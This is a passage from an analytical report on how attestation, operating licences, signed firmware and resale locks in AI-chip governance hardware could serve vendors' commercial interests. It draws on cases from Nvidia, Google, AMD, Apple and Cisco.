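Attestation could close that gap. In a hypothetical design, a GeForce card would sign a report of its model, firmware and some information about its surroundings, and send it to a verifier run by Nvidia. If the report passed, the verifier would return a licence valid for perhaps a week. Without a current licence, the card's firmware would slow AI work, much as the vGPU software slows an unlicensed VM. Most parts of this design resemble products that Nvidia already sells.

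Recognising a data centre is the difficult step, because the GeForce licence doesn't define the term and a location check accurate to hundreds of kilometres can't distinguish a server hall from a flat. Nvidia would need a proxy, such as the number of cards in one chassis or the hours they run without a break. A limit of four cards per chassis would catch many companies that rent out gaming cards, but also a university laboratory with eight cards on a bench.

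Enforcing the clause through a technical limit would give Nvidia a good deal more power, even if the wording stayed the same. Under the present contract, Nvidia would have to find the laboratory and accuse it of a breach, and the laboratory could argue that its bench isn't a data centre. With the technical limit, the cards would slow down first, and the laboratory would then have to persuade Nvidia to restore their speed.

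Some supporters of governance hardware count this power as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies may gain from monitoring if it lets them "segment the market and restrict products to their intended uses". They offer this as a reason for companies to accept the hardware, and it may well be a good one, but it also means that vendors could want the same mechanisms for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2024 a blogger writing as struct (2024) had already compared hardware governance based on attestation with digital rights management, which publishers use to control copies of films and games.

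If a public rule required the attestation, using it to enforce the GeForce clause would normally be commercial misuse. CSET's certified third party would have no reason to stop an approved buyer in Germany from training a model on gaming cards. Whether this was misuse would be less clear if the United States restricted gaming cards too, because a regulator might then want to limit large clusters of them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs in that case. It favours having chip companies make their gaming and data-centre designs more different. That would also leave less room for dispute over whether a limit served the regulator or the vendor.

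### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already slowed one kind of work on chips it sold. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for scarce graphics cards. Miners compute hashes, which are short numbers derived from data, and their income depends on their hash rate, the number their cards can compute per second. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that software for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect signs of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent. Nvidia said the purpose was to get the cards to gamers.

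The same announcement introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards without display outputs for professional miners. Wuebbling argued that the CMP cards wouldn't reduce the supply of gaming cards, because they didn't meet the specifications of a GeForce GPU. If that was right, Nvidia was selling miners chips that it couldn't have sold to gamers.

Nvidia said it would not limit cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. It later extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Buyers could therefore tell that those cards were limited. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported that the limiter did not rely on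 a driver setting alone.

The limiter made the mining cards much more attractive relative to gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed an ordinary RTX 3080 at 98 million hashes per second on 224 watts. The fastest CMP card managed 86 million on 320 watts, so a miner would have chosen it only if it was cheap. Halving the RTX 3080's rate brings it down to 49 million, well below the CMP card's. Nvidia's stated aim of helping gamers may have been sincere, but the limiter also protected a new product from competition with Nvidia's own gaming cards.

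The mining limiter's effect on the supply of gaming cards is hard to measure. Nvidia's CMP cards, which were sold for mining, brought in $550 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, but quarterly CMP revenue fell from $105 million to $24 million at the end of that year, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q4 FY22 results drive ahead*. Without a reliable count of the cards going to miners, outsiders had little chance of telling how many the limiter had kept for gamers.

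Miners eventually overcame most of the limiter's effect. Ethereum stopped using GPU mining in September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related currency and found that the new driver raised the card's mining rate from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second. The old driver had cut the card's speed on that work by more than a quarter.

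Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining was not commercial misuse as defined here, because Nvidia didn't rely on a public rule. But it shows that a vendor can single out one legal use of a general-purpose chip, slow it, sell a separate product for that use and later decide on its own to lift the limit. It is weaker evidence that a vendor could do the same to AI training, because Ethereum mining was a fixed algorithm with recognisable patterns, while AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which is also used in scientific simulations and in running finished AI models.

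### From software licences to operating licences

CNAS compares its proposed operating licence to the product licences that unlock proprietary software. Every data-centre AI chip would contain a security module, a hardened circuit that blocks the chip if its firmware is invalid or out of date. Where the rules require a licence key, the module would also block the chip if it lacked a current one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically. A regulator might withhold it if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required verification.

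The module would force users to install security updates, which is useful for closing a hole that smugglers exploit. But unless someone other than the vendor decided which updates were compulsory, an operator could not keep an old version to avoid a commercial restriction in the new one.

O'Gara and colleagues propose licences that expire after an agreed amount of work rather than on a date. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) at full speed and twice as long at half speed. The chip would need a protected counter rather than a secure clock. As with Intel On Demand, the issuer would sign each licence for one particular chip. A serial number that rises with each new licence would stop the operator from reusing an old one.

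| | Nvidia's vGPU licence | CNAS's proposal | O'Gara and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nvidia, through a server that it or the customer runs | The manufacturer or a regulator | A licence provider, perhaps several parties acting together |
| Expiry | On a date, with frequent renewal | At each periodic renewal | After a set amount of computation |
| Offline use | Possible with the customer's own server or a licence file on the machine | Until the next key is due | Until the licensed work runs out |
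| Behaviour on failure | Compute falls to an idle level after a grace period | The chip stops | The chip stops or runs at reduced capacity |
| Appeal | 30 days to correct a breach, or 5 days for a late payment, before Nvidia can end the agreement | No procedure in the published summary | Not specified; issuing rules are a matter for policymakers |

The vGPU system controls only the software for sharing a GPU, so a customer can often avoid it by running the whole chip directly. An operating licence would control the chip itself, so this workaround would not be available.

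A chip with a large licence and no network connection keeps working through an outage or a dispute, because nobody can recall the licence. For the same reason, a regulator that discovered a diversion would have to wait for the licence to run out. Smaller licences let the regulator act sooner, but they also give the issuer more chances to interrupt an honest customer. O'Gara and colleagues mention this trade-off but do not settle how large a licence should be.

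Neither proposal has a worked-out appeals process yet, and Nvidia's commercial terms are a poor model for one. Nvidia's software agreement, as revised in May 2026, lets the company suspend the software if a payment is overdue from the customer or from an authorised reseller. A customer that had paid its reseller on time could therefore still lose the software because the reseller was late in paying Nvidia. Such a term might be tolerable for office software, but it would be hard to defend in a public licensing system, where a suspension could stop a hospital's or a bank's AI service.

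### When the licence server goes away

Suppose an operator has 400 licensed VMs, each with one GPU, and uses Nvidia's cloud licence server with the default settings. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the operator loses contact with the server for ten days. VMs that keep running have full capability for seven days. But from Tuesday, the operator restarts a different group of 20 VMs at 9 each morning to install security updates. A VM that can't get a licence when it starts has full capability for only 20 minutes. On the plain reading of that rule, the restarted VMs can't use what remains of the seven days.

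By Sunday the operator has restarted 120 VMs, and all of them are close to idle. Tuesday's group loses nine days, Wednesday's eight, and so on down to four for Sunday's:

20 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4) = 780 VM-days

The grace period ends for the other 280 on the second Monday, and each loses the last three days, which adds 840 VM-days. The total is 1,620 of 4,000 possible VM-days, or about 40 per cent of the operator's capacity. If the operator rents each GPU for $3 an hour, it loses roughly $117,000. If it had stopped restarting machines when the outage began, it would have lost 1,200 VM-days but gone without the security updates. A power cut on the first Wednesday would be far worse, because every VM would have to restart and would slow down 20 minutes later.

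Some licences may remain unavailable even after the connection is restored. Nvidia (2025) warned in the notes for version 19 of its vGPU software that if a VM shuts down uncleanly, the server can keep its licence reserved for seven days. An operator that had paid for 400 licences and replaced 400 crashed VMs with new ones could therefore find no licences available. The operator can prevent this by setting a shorter loan period in advance.

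Customers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia's cloud by running their own licence server and choosing a longer grace period, but they can't remove it completely. In recent versions of the server, the licence file expires three years after download, according to Nvidia. Version 18 and later of the vGPU software require one of these server versions. Because the limit applies to the server's file rather than to individual licences, it probably affects customers with perpetual licences too. If Nvidia closed its licensing portal, these customers could be unable to replace their licence file once it expired, despite having a permanent right to use the software.

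A vendor can also close a licence system without harming anyone. In May 2026 Nvidia made Omniverse, its software for building 3D simulations, free to use, and customers no longer needed the licence server, according to Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*. Nvidia still wanted people to use Omniverse and could still sell them support. A vendor that had gone bankrupt, or wanted customers to replace eight-year-old chips, would have much less reason to drop the licence requirement. If such a vendor closed a system that issued operating licences, customers would lose the use of their hardware too, unless a continuity rule obliged someone else to keep issuing keys.

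## Signed firmware and attestation that exclude rival products

The keys behind a licence system also let a vendor control which other products work with its chip. Signed firmware and attestation keep out tampered code, but they check for the vendor's approval rather than for safety, so they can also reject a competitor's good product.

### How Nvidia's attestation works

Nvidia offers attestation mainly for confidential computing, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading a customer's data and AI models. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented H100. Before the hospital sends any data, the attestation check runs as follows.

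1. The hospital's software challenges the GPU, which signs measurements of its hardware settings, its start-up firmware (the VBIOS) and the firmware that the driver has loaded onto it. The signing key derives from secrets that Nvidia builds into each chip, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.
2. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
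3. The verifier fetches Nvidia's reference values for that VBIOS and driver version. They come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which Nvidia produces when it builds each release.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If they match, the GPU passes.

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) can do the verifier's work in the cloud and return a signed pass or fail. Nvidia says the system is meant to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The hospital has good reason to want that proof, because someone with access to the machine could otherwise try to load firmware that copies patient records.

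Nvidia decides what passes attestation because it certifies the GPUs, writes the reference values and can revoke releases it no longer trusts. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* calls a revoked driver or VBIOS "no longer usable" and tells customers to switch to another version. If a GPU running supported versions in normal production mode still doesn't match the reference values, the guide tells customers to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes.

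Failing attestation doesn't switch the GPU off, and the operator can still use it for ordinary work without confidential computing. But in a design that Nvidia publishes for running encrypted AI models, a key server releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation, so a GPU that fails can't run the model.

Outsiders can't inspect most of this. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed part of the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100. They couldn't establish which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and the company's patents identify different ones. They think this uncertainty makes no difference to security, but it does make it harder for a customer to tell whether Nvidia checks more than security requires. Nvidia's list of what the GPU measures includes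 "signed opaque data", which the company describes only as proprietary data structures.

### What operators can do without Nvidia's servers

Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that lets an operator run its own verifier, but the operator still needs Nvidia's servers for the reference values and the revocation status. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which keeps a local copy of both. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A local copy also goes out of date, so an operator that refreshes it once a month could go on trusting a revoked driver for weeks.

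Other companies can also build a verifier, because Nvidia publishes its reference values on a server that users can query, according to *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a document from the internet standards body IETF. Even so, Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia's own verifier, NRAS, to check Nvidia's GPUs.

| Task | Who can do it | What still depends on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a GPU as genuine | Nvidia | Everything |
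| Approve a firmware version | Nvidia signs it and publishes its reference values | Everything, since the chip won't load unsigned firmware |
| Check for revoked versions | The operator, with a local copy | The decision to revoke, and each update |
| Compare the measurements | Nvidia, the operator or a third party | The reference values |
| Decide what happens after a fail | Whoever relies on the result | Nothing |

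Customers have some choice in the case shown in the last row. The hospital could accept an old driver that Nvidia no longer supports if it runs its own verifier and has kept the reference values. It would then have to judge the security risk itself, which few hospitals could do.

Nvidia's terms, last modified in September 2026, make attestation free for development but require a paid licence for commercial use. The customer's order form sets the fees. The customer must keep usage records for at least three years after the subscription ends, and Nvidia can audit them, normally no more than once a year. If the customer has underpaid by more than 5 per cent, it must also pay for the audit.

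Under another clause, a customer may not stop its own users from going directly to Nvidia for attestation. This protects the hospital from a cloud company that might hide a failed result. It also keeps Nvidia in direct contact with its customers' users.

Charging for an optional security service is ordinary pricing, but charging more than the service costs to provide would be harder to justify if a public rule made attestation compulsory. For now, though, Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, which uses the same attestation, is free to neoclouds outside the United States.

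### How a safe product can fail

Attestation has already produced false alarms for some repaired Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia repairs some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and it fails attestation with drivers older than version 550.127.05 because they don't recognise the new values. Nvidia's advisory tells customers that this is not a security problem and that they should upgrade the driver.

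Nvidia could fix this easily because it had made both the repair and the list. If an independent workshop had done the same repair, only Nvidia could have released a driver and reference values that accepted it. Parts pairing creates a similar dependence, since a device accepts a replacement part only after the manufacturer has approved it.

A competitor's product can run into trouble at several points.

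| Product | What happens | Who could let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Modified firmware | The chip refuses to load it | Only Nvidia, by signing it |
| Independent driver | It can pass the GPU's check but fail a check on the rest of the machine | Whoever sets the rules for the machine |
| Another company's part | Its certificates don't lead back to Nvidia | A verifier that also trusts the other company |
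| Unsupported version | Nvidia has published no reference values or has revoked them | Nvidia, or a verifier that accepts other values |

Independent drivers are less exposed to exclusion than they might seem. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer loaded a modified kernel driver and found that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The CPU's own attestation has to cover the driver. The hospital, or whoever else sets the rules for the whole machine, could therefore approve an independent driver without asking Nvidia.

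Certificates are a harder barrier. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* specifies that a GPU passes attestation only if its certificates belong to Nvidia. That makes sense for checking whether a GPU is a genuine Nvidia product, but if a cloud customer demanded the same result from every component in a server, a rival's network card would fail however secure it was. Nvidia says it doesn't support certificates from anyone else on its separate security chips, so a server maker couldn't vouch for those chips itself.

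Firmware version rules can also restrict operators. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the firmware and driver combinations Nvidia supports for secure AI work. After an operator installs Hopper server firmware 1.8.0, Nvidia doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Like the compulsory updates in CNAS's proposal, this closes old security holes but would also lock in any commercial restriction that came with an update.

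CSET's certified third party would have no reason to reject any of these products if an independent review found them safe. Nvidia is not known to have used attestation to shut out a competitor, so the best evidence comes from an older dispute over its firmware and from smartphones.

### Nouveau and the missing signature

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's GPUs, written largely without the company's help. A graphics card starts at a low clock speed, and the driver then raises it to the normal speed, a step known as reclocking. The GeForce GTX 700 series cards were the last that Nouveau could reclock well.

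Nvidia began to require signed firmware in 2014, with the second version of its Maxwell generation, according to slides that the kernel developer Dave Airlie presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference. It supplied some signed firmware for Nouveau, an open source Linux driver, but none that could change clock speeds, so the cards stayed at their startup speed. Nvidia later released technical documents on Maxwell and its successor, Pascal. TechRadar's *Nvidia gives a major boost to Nouveau open source driver for Linux* welcomed the documents but noted that they wouldn't fix the clock speed problem. Even with the documents, developers couldn't run their own firmware on the chips without Nvidia's signature.

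Nvidia could have signed and published reclocking firmware for Nouveau without giving up its key, and it eventually did something close to that. The usual security reasons for signing firmware therefore don't explain why Nouveau had none.

Nvidia's GPUs have contained a GPU System Processor (GSP) since the Turing generation of 2018, and Nvidia moved much of the driver's work into its firmware. Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship this firmware. In 2023, Airlie told the conference that Linux could now run these GPUs at full speed, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, included this support.

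The GSP firmware solves only part of the problem. It doesn't help cards older than the RTX 20 series, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, so a GTX 1080 from 2016 still has the old problem. The firmware is also closed, and Nvidia doesn't keep its interface stable between versions, so a new release can force Nouveau's developers to rewrite part of their driver. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* warned readers not to expect Nouveau to match the speed of Nvidia's own driver. Nvidia does now help with independent drivers. In September 2025, one of its engineers submitted patches for Nova, a newer open-source driver that uses the GSP (Courbot, 2025).

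It isn't clear that Nvidia meant to hold Nouveau back, since anyone who uses Nouveau has already bought an Nvidia card. Secrecy may have mattered more. Airlie's slides describe how Nvidia moved its "secrets" into the GSP and announced an open version of its kernel driver in May 2022. Holding Nouveau back may still have helped Nvidia commercially, because its driver licence bans the use of GeForce cards in data centres, and a good independent driver would weaken that ban. The effect on AI companies would have been small, because most of them also need Nvidia's CUDA software.

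No public rule was involved, so this was not commercial misuse as defined here. The case matters for governance hardware mainly because it shows how long a signature requirement can shut out an independent product without anyone having to justify it. The restriction eased about nine years after the first restricted cards, and only for newer hardware. An operator that expects to replace its AI chips after five or six years couldn't wait that long.

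### Phones that Google hasn't certified

GrapheneOS is an independent version of Android focused on security and privacy. Its users can install ordinary Android apps, but some don't work because of Play Integrity, a Google service that checks phones. The security paper *I-HITL* (2026) explains that the app requests a check and gets back a verdict signed by Google. The app's developer then decides how to use the verdict, and a bank may reject any phone that fails.

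Google announced Play Integrity in 2022 to replace SafetyNet, an older check that it shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). The security rationale is that criminals use altered phones and apps to commit fraud. Android Developers Blog (2025) also promotes related tools that make it harder to modify and redistribute an app. One of these tools benefits Google commercially, because it prompts users who got a protected app elsewhere to get it from Google Play.

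GrapheneOS argues that the check will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition", in a statement quoted by droid.tools. It claims to be far more secure than the systems Google accepts. GrapheneOS has an interest in the dispute, but it also offers developers an alternative, which is to use Android's separate hardware attestation function. This function reports whose key signed the phone's operating system, so an app can accept GrapheneOS's official keys without contacting Google's servers, according to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*.

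This alternative weakens the argument that banks must reject every uncertified system to be safe. But it gives banks more work, since each would have to choose which systems to trust and keep its list up to date. A bank with 5 million customers, 500 of whom use GrapheneOS, may well not bother.

The restrictions have spread. In May 2026 GrapheneOS extended its complaint to Apple's App Attest and Google's reCAPTCHA, according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026). In December, *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars* (Faisal, 2026) described users who had lost access to car controls, banking apps and government identity apps.

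Google can put GrapheneOS at a disadvantage without stopping it from running, by offering a convenient attestation check that banks and carmakers each adopt for their own reasons. Nvidia's attestation could put rival products at a disadvantage in the same way if cloud customers, insurers and regulators all began to treat a pass from NRAS as the normal proof that a machine is secure.

The identity apps most closely resemble the problem with governance hardware, because a person may need Google to approve their phone before they can use a public service. A government could avoid this by accepting any system that passes an independent security review.

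### Anderson's warning about trusted computing

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, described this danger more than 20 years ago. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed an alliance in October 1999 to promote "trusted computing", a plan to put a security chip in PCs. In *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced*, Markoff (2002) reports that Anderson called the plan a smoke screen that established companies were using to protect their markets.

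*Cryptography and Competition Policy* (2003) gives Anderson's fuller argument. The security chip would record which hardware and software a PC was running and prove it to other companies. A film studio's server, for example, could refuse to send a film unless the PC ran an approved player. The owner could still change the software, but the films and any other files protected this way would stop opening. Control would therefore pass from the PC's owner to whichever companies decided what to approve.

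Anderson expected software companies to use this for lock-in. His example was a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office. Suppose that training and file conversion would cost it $300,000. Microsoft can then charge up to about $300,000 more than a rival before the firm gains by leaving. Now suppose that 1,000 clients have sent the firm protected documents, and that getting each client's permission to move them takes $500 of staff time. Leaving now costs:

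$300,000 + 1,000 × $500 = $800,000

Microsoft can raise its prices by a further $500,000 without improving Office. Anderson concluded that if trusted computing made switching twice as hard, the value of Microsoft's software business should double.

Microsoft replied that its system would only let applications enforce rules that the user and the provider had agreed on, and would not censor data or take control of anyone's computer. It added that there would be no central authority, since each application vendor would decide which systems to accept. Other defenders said Anderson was exaggerating, because unapproved programs would still run.

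Anderson thought a rival could be worse off if many companies decided separately whether to trust its product than if one central authority did. A company with a new version of Linux could sue a central authority that unfairly refused to certify it, but it couldn't easily sue or persuade dozens of film studios, record companies and software firms in different countries. GrapheneOS faces a similar difficulty with banks. Anderson also pointed out that users could switch the security functions off, but would then lose the keys to their protected files.

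EFF (2003), a digital rights group, accepted that the new hardware could improve security but objected to letting outsiders enforce rules against an owner's wishes. It proposed an override that would keep the owner in charge.

Anderson suggested that regulators ask whether a restriction leaves consumers better or worse off overall. He also wanted the law to stop protecting such mechanisms when companies used them against competitors, much as British patent law had once made a patent unenforceable if its owner imposed an unlawful tie. His consumer test is broader than the test for commercial misuse used here, since it covers harm unrelated to a public rule. It is also harder to apply, because it depends on the same kind of estimate that makes locked features hard to judge.

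### Which predictions came true

Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, made several predictions specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The security chip may move inside the main processor | True. Many PC processors now include its functions, and Nvidia's H100 has its own root of trust |
| People can modify open-source systems, but the modified versions won't get approval | Largely true on phones when an app requires Play Integrity; mostly false on PCs |
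| By 2008, PC owners may find it intolerably costly to turn trusted computing off | False. People can still run Linux on most PCs and use a bank's website |
| Microsoft could lock Word documents so that rival programs can't open them | Mostly false. Other programs open ordinary Word files, though companies can restrict chosen documents |
| In 2010, a US president may be able to turn off all the PCs in China | False. Anderson admitted that this might be an exaggeration |

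Anderson correctly predicted how the exclusion would work, but he expected Microsoft to bring it to office PCs within five years. The clearest case came later, from Google on phones. A likely reason is that Microsoft dropped most of its original plan, while banks and shops on the web kept accepting almost any computer. On Android, Google supplied both the main app store and the attestation check, so developers could easily use the check's results.

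AI data centres resemble phones in this respect, because Nvidia makes the chip, the firmware, the usual driver and the attestation service. Unlike phone buyers, though, some data centre buyers are large enough to bargain. An operator can also leave confidential computing off and keep its GPUs working, much as a PC owner could ignore the security chip. An export rule that accepted only Nvidia's attestation would take that choice away, and a rival's firmware could then fail a legal requirement even if it were safe. Huizenga's June text doesn't go that far, since it also allows for on-site audits and timed pings.

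## Controlling resale through ownership, licences and location

A vendor's old chips compete with its new ones, because an operator that buys a used GPU may not order a new GPU. The vendor also earns nothing from the used sale. To discourage such sales, a vendor can bind the chip to one machine or account, refuse to transfer the software licence the chip needs, or refuse service outside an approved region. Governance hardware would make all of these easier because it would already check a chip's identity, owner and location. So far, evidence of these practices comes mostly from server processors, phones and network equipment.

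### Processors that work in only one maker's servers

Platform Secure Boot, a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors, can permanently restrict a processor to one manufacturer's boards. AMD described the lock in a statement to the server review site ServeTheHome (2020), and Khatri and Phelps (2019) explain in *Defense in-depth* how Dell uses it.

1. AMD ships the processor unlocked, so at first it works on any compatible board.
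2. When someone first powers it on in a board that uses the feature, a small security processor inside the chip sets one-time fuses. These bind the chip to the server maker's firmware signing key.
3. At every later start, the security processor checks the board's firmware before it lets the main cores run. If the firmware fails the check, the server doesn't boot.

Nobody can reset the fuses. A processor from a Dell server will work in another Dell server that uses the same key, but not in a Supermicro server. According to Dell's note, the same restriction applies to a new processor that a customer buys separately and installs in a Dell server.

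The lock has a real security purpose. Malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall, and a fuse that an attacker could reset would offer less protection. In a statement published in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, Dell acknowledged that the lock limits reuse, but it considered moving processors to other brands a "rather limited use case" and preferred to err on the side of security. ServeTheHome also found that some large customers were asking for this kind of protection.

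Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), another server maker, gets much of the same protection without locking the processor. It puts the root of trust in its own management controller, which stays with the server, and leaves the processor free to move. HPE first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself. The two designs may not resist exactly the same attacks, but HPE's makes it harder to argue that secure firmware requires permanently locking the most valuable part. Dell's *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* also advertises the lock for another purpose, summing up the feature as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps".

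Processor swaps are an ordinary part of the server trade. Some customers buy a server with a cheap processor, replace it with a better one from another seller and resell the original. Recyclers break up large cloud companies' custom servers because few other buyers can use them whole. The lock hinders both practices, and Lenovo uses it as well as Dell. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* confirmed the lock on Lenovo's EPYC servers after a user reported locked workstations, and ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* later relayed reports of locked desktops.

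Buyers can't see whether a processor is locked, so the lock can also lower the price of processors that aren't. Suppose an unlocked used processor is worth $1,000 to a typical buyer and a locked one $300, and that 30 per cent of those on sale are locked. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than:

0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $300 = $790

The owner of an unlocked processor then loses $210 unless they can prove where the processor has been. ServeTheHome advised sellers to record which server each processor came from.

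A regulator might have a good reason to bind AI chips to specific servers, since smugglers can pull GPUs out of a registered server and ship them separately. But it wouldn't need a fuse to do this, because CSET's certified third party could bind a chip to its server, check the next owner and then bind the chip to a new server. Nvidia isn't known to lock its data-centre GPUs to one maker's servers the way Dell does with EPYC processors.

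### Phones that still belong to someone else

Apple's Activation Lock links a device to an account, and the owner can remove the link. During setup, an iPhone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server. If the lock is on, setup can't continue until the user enters the account details of the person who turned it on, according to Apple's *Activation Lock security*. The lock makes a stolen phone much less useful, and most owners probably want it.

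A phone can stay locked if its owner gives it away without releasing it. Peter Schindler, founder of the Colorado recycler The Wireless Alliance, told iFixit, which sells repair parts and campaigns for easier repair, that his company received 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month. Digital Trends reported that these were "parted out or scrapped" instead of going to new users. The figure dates from 2019, and Schindler would profit from unlocking the phones. It doesn't show how many worked or how many were stolen, so it is only a rough guide to the number of reusable phones lost.

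Some of these owners had tried to reset their phones properly, but restoring an iPhone through recovery mode erases its data and leaves the lock on. Recovery mode may be the only option if the screen is broken. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that about 20 per cent of the ones he received were locked, at that time by a firmware password rather than Activation Lock. By 2023 he was getting MacBooks from 2020 that Activation Lock had made unusable. AppleInsider's *Right-to-repair advocate urges Apple to let resellers bypass security protocols* reports that many of them came from businesses, schools and government bodies, and that he wanted Apple to let him remove the lock.

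Apple didn't need to refuse any sale to produce this result. The same could happen to AI chips if a neocloud with 5,000 GPUs went bankrupt and dismissed the staff who could release them. An ownership transfer procedure would therefore have to work even when the owner had disappeared, without making it easy for thieves to impersonate a liquidator.

### A used switch that needs a new licence

Cisco, which makes network equipment, controls resale through software licences. It tells buyers that its hardware "may be freely resold or leased", but the software that runs the hardware normally doesn't transfer with it, so a second owner needs a new licence. Under Cisco's *Software License Transfer and Re-Use Policy* (2023), most transfers need Cisco's consent and a fee equal to the price of a new licence, even though the first owner has already paid for one.

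A buyer of used Cisco equipment who wants technical support must let Cisco inspect it. The buyer completes a checklist about the site and the equipment, sends technical details of the product and network, and gets a quote for inspection and relicensing. Cisco charges the inspection fee for each chassis, even if the equipment fails the inspection. Equipment that passes is eligible for a support contract but doesn't get a warranty.

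Cisco says the programme protects its intellectual property and the customer's network. Both are reasonable aims, and an inspection could catch damaged equipment. But Cisco also sells refurbished equipment, at 25 to 75 per cent below list price, with a full warranty and no relicensing. Suppose a switch lists at $10,000 and an independent reseller offers a used one for $3,000. The buyer must also pay two fees set by Cisco, $4,000 for a licence and $1,000 for an inspection. The total is $8,000, while Cisco would charge $2,500 to $7,500 for its own refurbished switch.

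The policy's exceptions show that a transfer doesn't have to cost this much. Companies can transfer licences free of charge to affiliates or as part of a merger. Customers in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can also transfer them to each other for free, if the licence is perpetual and Cisco or an authorised reseller first sold the software there. A French company can therefore pass such a licence to a German one without a new fee, while a company in Ohio selling to one in Texas normally can't. The difference very likely comes from European law on used software, since security can't explain it.

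Cisco has also added technical enforcement. Its Smart Licensing system keeps a device linked to the first buyer's account, and iFixit warned that repeated licence alerts on a used device could deter buyers. iFixit did not say how much the used market would suffer. An alert is much milder than an operating licence that stops the chip, although a vendor could use the same customer records for both.

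### Regions and prices

Regional restrictions let a company charge different prices in different countries. In the mid-2000s, Hewlett-Packard began coding some printers sold in Europe to reject genuine HP cartridges with usable ink if they were bought in the United States, where a weak dollar had made them cheaper.

A location check built for export control would also work well for blocking resale between regions, since it can easily tell India from Germany. If a vendor sold a chip for $25,000 in India and $30,000 in Germany, traders could make up to $5,000 per chip, less shipping and taxes, by buying in India and selling in Germany. The vendor could end that trade by having the firmware accept only the region of first sale. If both countries were approved destinations, CSET's third party would let the chip move.

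Nvidia's published regional limits mostly concern service. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its complete AI computers, offer some on-site help only in certain places and give no refund where it is unavailable. A customer that pays for replacement parts within four hours must tell Nvidia when it moves a machine. Nvidia may then provide slower service for up to four weeks, or permanently reduce the level of service if it doesn't offer four-hour replacement at the new site. These terms don't stop the machine from working there, and they look like ordinary logistics, since a company can't deliver a part in four hours without a depot nearby.

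### Telling an export check from a commercial veto

Suppose an operator in India wants to sell 800 used GPUs to a cloud company in Germany. A proper export check would establish who the buyer is, where the chips will run and who will use them. A buyer could fail the check for giving a false address or for having sent earlier chips to a front company. The check would not need to cover the sale price or whether the buyer also uses AMD's chips.

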